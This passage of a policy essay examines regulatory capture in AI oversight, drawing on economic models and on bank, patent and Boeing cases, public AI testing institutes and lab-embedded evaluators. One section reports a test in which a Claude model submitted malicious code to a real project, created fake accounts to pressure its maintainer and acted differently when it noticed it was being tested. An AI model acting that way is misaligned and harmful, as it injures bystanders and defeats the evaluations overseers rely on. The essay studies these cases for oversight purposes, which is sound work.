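The proposal may also set the agenda, because it assumes that labs will agree on the limits among themselves, and a debate over which measure to use would not question that assumption. Officials might instead want to set the limits themselves, inspect unreleased models, or penalize labs that exceed a limit without permission. Competing labs that agree to hold back products might also need government approval under competition law, which would give officials an opportunity to ask for more.

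How a limit would affect the balance of power depends on details that nobody has settled. If every lab had to respect it, slower labs could catch up, which would reduce the danger of one lab pulling far ahead. But if proving that safeguards are adequate required hundreds of specialists and enormous computing power, the richest labs would pass first and the limit would protect their lead.

A proposal is more likely to be useful expertise if outsiders can check the reasoning, if the company would lose something its rivals would not, and if the company would accept someone else running the scheme. OpenAI's proposal meets the second condition, at least on paper, because a lab near the frontier would reach a limit before most others. It is much less certain that outsiders could check compliance, since the relevant scores would come from models that only the labs can test.

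### Whether pressure reduced influence

No study has used the same method to measure the industry's influence before and after the clashes of 2026. Wei and colleagues conducted their interviews in 2024, and the newest Reuters articles in Birhane's sample are from March 2025. The cases suggest that the industry's influence changed form more than it shrank.

In early 2025 companies could hope to avoid federal oversight of their models entirely. After Mythos, the administration accepted that it needed some kind of review, and even Sacks could only delay and shorten it. Companies lost the argument about whether officials should look at their models first, but they gained more say in how officials would do so. They advised on the May draft, agreed to the 30 days and then worked with officials on the August framework.

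AI companies had the least influence when officials believed there was an emergency. Work on the June order did not protect Anthropic from the export controls ten days later. Its concessions afterward brought it closer to the government. The pressure made Anthropic more obedient, but it also gave the company's staff more chances to explain to officials what a dangerous model looks like.

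## Whether independent regulators are captured less often

Officials need to know how to recognize a dangerous model, but if they learn this mainly from the companies that build such models, they may come to judge the danger as those companies do. A common proposal is to create a regulator that neither companies nor politicians can direct. Economists have worked out how such independence could prevent capture, and studies of banks and patents give some evidence of whether it would.

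### A model of capture

Laffont and Tirole set out the standard model in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published in a journal in 1991). In the model, Congress pays for a monopoly's service and wants to know whether the firm's costs are high or low. The firm knows, but Congress has to rely on an agency, which finds proof with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. The agency can report proof or pretend it found none, but it can't invent proof.

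A low-cost firm would like the agency to hide from Congress that its costs are low. When Congress doesn't know a firm's costs, it must offer terms that a high-cost firm could accept, and these give a low-cost firm an extra profit, R. The firm would lose that profit if Congress learned the truth, so it would spend up to R to keep the finding hidden.

Not all of that money would benefit the officials. Outright bribes are uncommon, so firms usually offer other things, such as a job after government, friendship, donations to a politician who oversees the agency, or silence about the agency's mistakes. Laffont and Tirole assume that each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + k dollars. The number k is larger when the law punishes such favours or when officials would feel that they were betraying the public. The firm's best offer is worth R/(1 + k) to the agency, so the agency will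 report honestly if

reward for reporting ≥ R/(1 + k).

Suppose hiding a finding is worth $100 million to a company. The reward for honesty must then be at least $50 million if k is 1, but only $20 million if k is 4.

No official gets $20 million for writing a report, even including the value of promotion and prestige, so it is usually more practical to make favours more expensive or hidden findings less valuable. To extend the original model slightly, suppose a second tester would expose the hidden finding 60% of the time. Hiding it would then gain the company only $40 million on average. With k at 1, the necessary reward would fall to $20 million, as it did when k rose to 4.

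The usual safeguards change different parts of the calculation:

| Safeguard | What it changes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A cooling-off period before officials may join a company they regulated | Raises k, because a job years away is a weaker reward | Good candidates may avoid the regulator, which lowers p |
| Secure funding for several years | Raises p by paying for investigations, and stops politicians from cutting the budget after an unwelcome report | Officials whose budget is safe whatever they do may not try very hard |
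| In-house testing | Raises p, because the regulator relies less on the company's own results | Officials find more but have no more reason to report it |
| A second tester that can publish | Makes a hidden finding less valuable to the company | Both testers may depend on the company for access |

Laffont and Tirole expect Congress to respond mainly by reducing R. It gives the firm weaker incentives to cut its costs, which leaves less extra profit to protect but makes the service less efficient. In their main model, no favours change hands, because Congress has made them pointless. The threat of capture still reduces efficiency, so a lack of bribes does not show that the problem is small.

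This basic version assumes that the government needs the firm even if its costs are high. If Congress can refuse to deal with a high-cost firm, a low-cost firm gains nothing by pretending to have high costs. Something similar could apply to AI. If a lab may release a model unless testers prove it dangerous, an official can help the lab by finding nothing. If the lab must first prove the model safe, an inconclusive test doesn't help it.

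The influence of opposing groups doesn't necessarily cancel out. Laffont and Tirole imagine a polluting firm that wants to hide its low costs from Congress. Its neighbours also want the costs hidden, because Congress will then order less production. Similarly, a lab that wants to sell a model and an army that wants to use it might both prefer to keep a worrying test result secret.

In this model, Congress wants only what is best for the public, an assumption Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification. Pressure from such politicians helps because they reward officials for telling them the truth, but politicians who would rather not hear the truth can punish officials for telling it. If an honest report would cost officials the equivalent of $10 million in lost budgets and careers, the reward in the example with k at 4 would have to rise from $20 million to $30 million. A company may also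 find it cheaper to win over one politician than a whole agency, which in effect lowers k.

The model applies less well to AI because it relies on hard proof. A firm's accounts may establish its costs, but specialists can disagree about what a safety test shows. An agency rewarded for every alarming result would be tempted to exaggerate.

### Banks with two examiners

Strict and lenient regulators are hard to compare because companies often choose who regulates them. The comparison is easier in American banking. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. A bank in the scheme can't choose the easier examiner, and there is no reason for its finances to get worse just as the federal examiner arrives.

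Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013, journal version 2014) to study examinations from 1996 to 2010, in which examiners scored banks from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern). Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that left a bank with a score of 3 or worse. State examiners made slightly more of the upgrades. The gap was widest in management scores, which depend most on judgement. While federal examiners were in charge, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

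Strict examiners are not necessarily right, but bank failures were more common in states whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts. A bank was also more likely to end up as a "problem bank" if federal examiners had been tougher on it in the past than state examiners. This second result is partly circular, because a problem bank is one that examiners score 4 or 5. The researchers also accept that these links don't prove that leniency caused the trouble.

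Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking. Local unemployment explained the most leniency, which suggests that state examiners did not want to crack down on banks while the local economy was struggling. They also had less money and fewer skilled staff. A cooling-off period would not have helped with either problem, but better funding might have. Officials who oversee AI may go easy on labs for similar reasons if they worry about jobs, investment or falling behind China, even if no lab has offered them anything.

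The study also found that when federal and state supervisors began taking turns examining these banks, instead of both examining them in every period, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the scheme. That probably reflects softer supervision more than healthier banks, and it is a reason to have two examiners look at the same company at the same time. Early strictness may also have lasting effects. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), which uses the same rotation, argues that banks examiners identified as troubled early in the 2008 financial crisis were likely to face more scrutiny throughout it.

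### Patent examiners and their future employers

Patents provide better evidence that the prospect of a job can influence an official. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all of those firms are law firms that file applications for inventors. They pay well, and a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000, whereas an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years.

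Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure adjusts for differences in how generous examiners are and how good firms' applications are. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not pick the strongest ones from a favourite firm.

These examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might well have looked for work, so a liking for the firms they joined may not fully explain the favouritism. It was also stronger in years when firms were hiring more examiners. Later patents cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

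Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend cooling-off periods, because a ban might put good people off joining the patent office and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. They also cite research finding that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's financial markets regulator, tend to hire its harsher prosecutors. If employers want skill more than favours, the prospect of a private job could make an official tougher.

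The temptation to favor a future employer could be much greater at an AI testing body, because labs have offered leading researchers tens of millions of dollars. But a tester who hopes to join a lab might impress it more by finding a serious flaw than by missing one. Nobody can tell which effect is stronger without records of which models each tester worked on and where they went afterwards.

### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

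The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, authorises some Boeing employees to carry out safety checks on its behalf. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, called the FAA's poor oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture".

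The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to both accidents, until after the first crash. This differs somewhat from the failure that Laffont and Tirole describe, in which a regulator knows the truth and hides it. In the model's terms, p was too low, so officials had no finding to suppress.

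Delegation helps to explain why. Business Jet Traveler reported that one of the authorised Boeing employees raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design enough to address them. The inspector general's audit, as quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, found that Boeing's arrangements "do not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent" (ODA personnel are the employees who make the checks). A company can influence these employees without doing them favours, because it already pays their salaries and decides on their promotions.

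The 737 MAX is only one aircraft, and nobody knows whether government engineers working alone would have caught the problem. Delegation also gives the FAA access to expertise that it would struggle to hire. But an agency that delegates its checks still needs enough specialists to understand the results. The auditors made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them, but the auditors doubted that existing oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems at Boeing.

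### Proof of capture, and independence on paper

These cases look different under Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence that the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest.

The bank study finds a difference in policy and some evidence that it was harmful, but it points to unemployment and scarce resources rather than anything banks did. The patent study comes closer to showing capture, because it connects favourable decisions to particular employers and finds that the patents were worse. But the firms may not have asked for anything. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that an unspoken understanding would produce the same figures, and it would be hard to show that anyone intended it. In the Boeing case, the harm is beyond dispute and the company kept information from its regulator. But withholding information from officials is different from winning them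 over, and Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules.

Contact with companies is even weaker evidence of capture, because a regulator can meet companies often, quote them at length and still decide against them. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to protect the rules from legal challenge.

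Legal independence is also a poor guide to how freely officials act. Martino Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007), a study of regulators in Western Europe, found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found that central banks with more legal independence had lower inflation in industrial countries, but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the central bank's governor was replaced was a better guide to inflation than legal independence. A comparable test for an AI regulator would be whether its head could publish something the government or a leading lab disliked and still be in office a year later.

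### The public bodies that test AI

Three public bodies play a large part in overseeing frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
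|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal powers** | Cannot block a release itself, though its parent department controls exports | Cannot block a release | The AI Act lets the Commission order a model's restriction or withdrawal and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Funding** | An operating budget of $15 million in July 2026 | The British government committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the institute | The EU budget, through the Commission |
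| **Staff origins** | Its predecessor hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead its safety work in 2024 | Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI | Commission officials, and specialists on contracts |
| **Access to models** | Companies grant it by agreement | Companies grant it by agreement | The Act lets the Commission demand access, including to source code |
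| **Freedom to publish** | It published a critical evaluation of China's DeepSeek in 2025, but outsiders have not seen its results from the June 2026 dispute over Fable | It publishes research and test results, including some that embarrass labs | The Act requires it to protect trade secrets |

The EU AI Office has by far the strongest formal powers. A lab that refused to cooperate could face a large fine, whereas the American and British bodies depend on goodwill or on other parts of government. But the Commission also wants to build up Europe's AI industry, so its staff may face the same conflict as state bank examiners in a weak economy.

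None of the three has much protection from the politicians or commissioners above it, and the American centre is the clearest example. Its own department had banned foreigners from Fable. If the centre's researchers thought as highly of the model's safeguards as Anthropic says, the centre needed more independence from the department than from the lab.

Hiring people from labs is not necessarily a mistake. People who have trained large models may be the only ones who know which questions to ask. The patent study is also about future employers, not past ones. But former lab staff may still have friends at their old companies or own shares in them, so a regulator needs to know about those ties before assigning them to a test.

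The UK institute has shown that a body without legal powers can publish findings that reflect badly on a lab. Its October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, described a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. When it repeated the scenario, attacks were no less common if the model was told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

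The report was awkward for the institute too, because it had run its test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. In an assessment the same month, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

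This is a good sign, but a limited one, because Anthropic has presented itself as unusually concerned about safety and could hardly have denied an incident that affected a real software project. Stronger evidence would be the institute publishing something equally damaging about a lab that had threatened to withdraw access. Outsiders also can't count findings that a testing body chose not to publish.

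### Evaluators inside the labs

The labs have also begun to give private evaluators inside access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

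METR's position is weaker than a bank examiner's. An examiner has a legal right of access and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR was there at Anthropic's invitation. Such access is worth a great deal to an evaluator and may take the lab little effort to provide. In Laffont and Tirole's model, this would make k, the amount a firm must spend beyond each dollar of benefit its regulator receives, very low and possibly negative. METR's staff may be entirely honest, but the arrangement relies on their honesty more than a legal right of access would.

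METR has still said that Anthropic's models may have crossed an early warning threshold, which is evidence against the view that Anthropic has simply captured it. But Anthropic's redactions show how a lab can let evaluators publish their conclusions while keeping outsiders from checking them.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delays matter more as research speeds up, because the lab makes more progress in the meantime.

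Having four assessors should make it harder to hide a problem, as long as their work overlaps. If each examines a different subject, the others may never learn of a problem that one misses or plays down. Working at both companies could help METR notice when one is doing something unusual, but a quarrel with one might also make the other more nervous about letting METR in.

These evaluators can see what release controls miss, such as how a lab uses a model it has not launched. They could warn a government that a lab was getting too far ahead, but they can't intervene themselves. Officials would need the legal power to act on the warning, and the evaluators would need permission to pass on evidence too sensitive to publish.

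### Ball's case for private regulators

Dean Ball, who later worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, thinks private bodies could do much of a regulator's job. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a central government regulator would be prone to capture by AI companies and others.

Ball accepts the usual worry that those companies know far more than officials, who find it hard not to defer to them. But he says that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. He is at least as worried about everyone else, because AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies. If one agency could make rules for all uses of AI, each profession would ask it for protection, perhaps a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with the profession's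 work. Ball would rather leave such conflicts to elected legislators.

Ball also doubts that the government could do the job well. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress often fails to fund what it asks for. His example is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces controls on AI chips and had bipartisan support but too little money and outdated computer systems. A year later, the same bureau was restricting Anthropic's models. He adds that labs would be reluctant to share sensitive information with an agency that might use it against them.

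Under Ball's plan, the government would authorise and oversee several private regulators. A lab could choose to join one, which would check that the lab met a higher standard of care. In return, people could not sue the lab for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. Ball wants regulation to cover a company's whole conduct, including its use of models internally, so his plan could cover models that a review before release would miss because they are only used internally.

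The obvious weakness of Ball's plan is that labs would choose their regulators. They would have a reason to pick the most accommodating one, and regulators would have a reason to accommodate them. Agarwal and colleagues mention the mortgage lender Countrywide, which moved to a different federal supervisor in 2007 after its existing ones had raised concerns about its property appraisals and some of its loans. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but a government office would have to enforce them. That office could lack money, expertise and political protection, just as he expects a central regulator would.

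Competition does not always reward leniency, since a strict regulator's approval might be worth more to a lab that wanted to reassure customers or insurers. Ball expects philanthropists to fund private bodies, so they need not rely on the labs for money. Private bodies may also hire faster and use better tools, but he acknowledges that, by most accounts, the American and British AI institutes recruited good specialists despite government pay and hiring rules.

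The plan is also voluntary, so it is a poor defence against a takeover. A lab that wanted to escape control could stay out and accept the risk of being sued. A cautious company would probably join, but it may have needed less supervision anyway. The legal protection also has a drawback, because lawsuits can compensate victims and reveal hidden documents.

A government could keep much of Ball's plan without letting labs choose their regulators. It could make membership compulsory above some level of capability and assign each lab two private regulators, both free to report to officials. Each regulator would know that the other might find whatever it had missed. The government would still have to decide which private regulators to authorise, and companies would have a strong reason to influence that choice.
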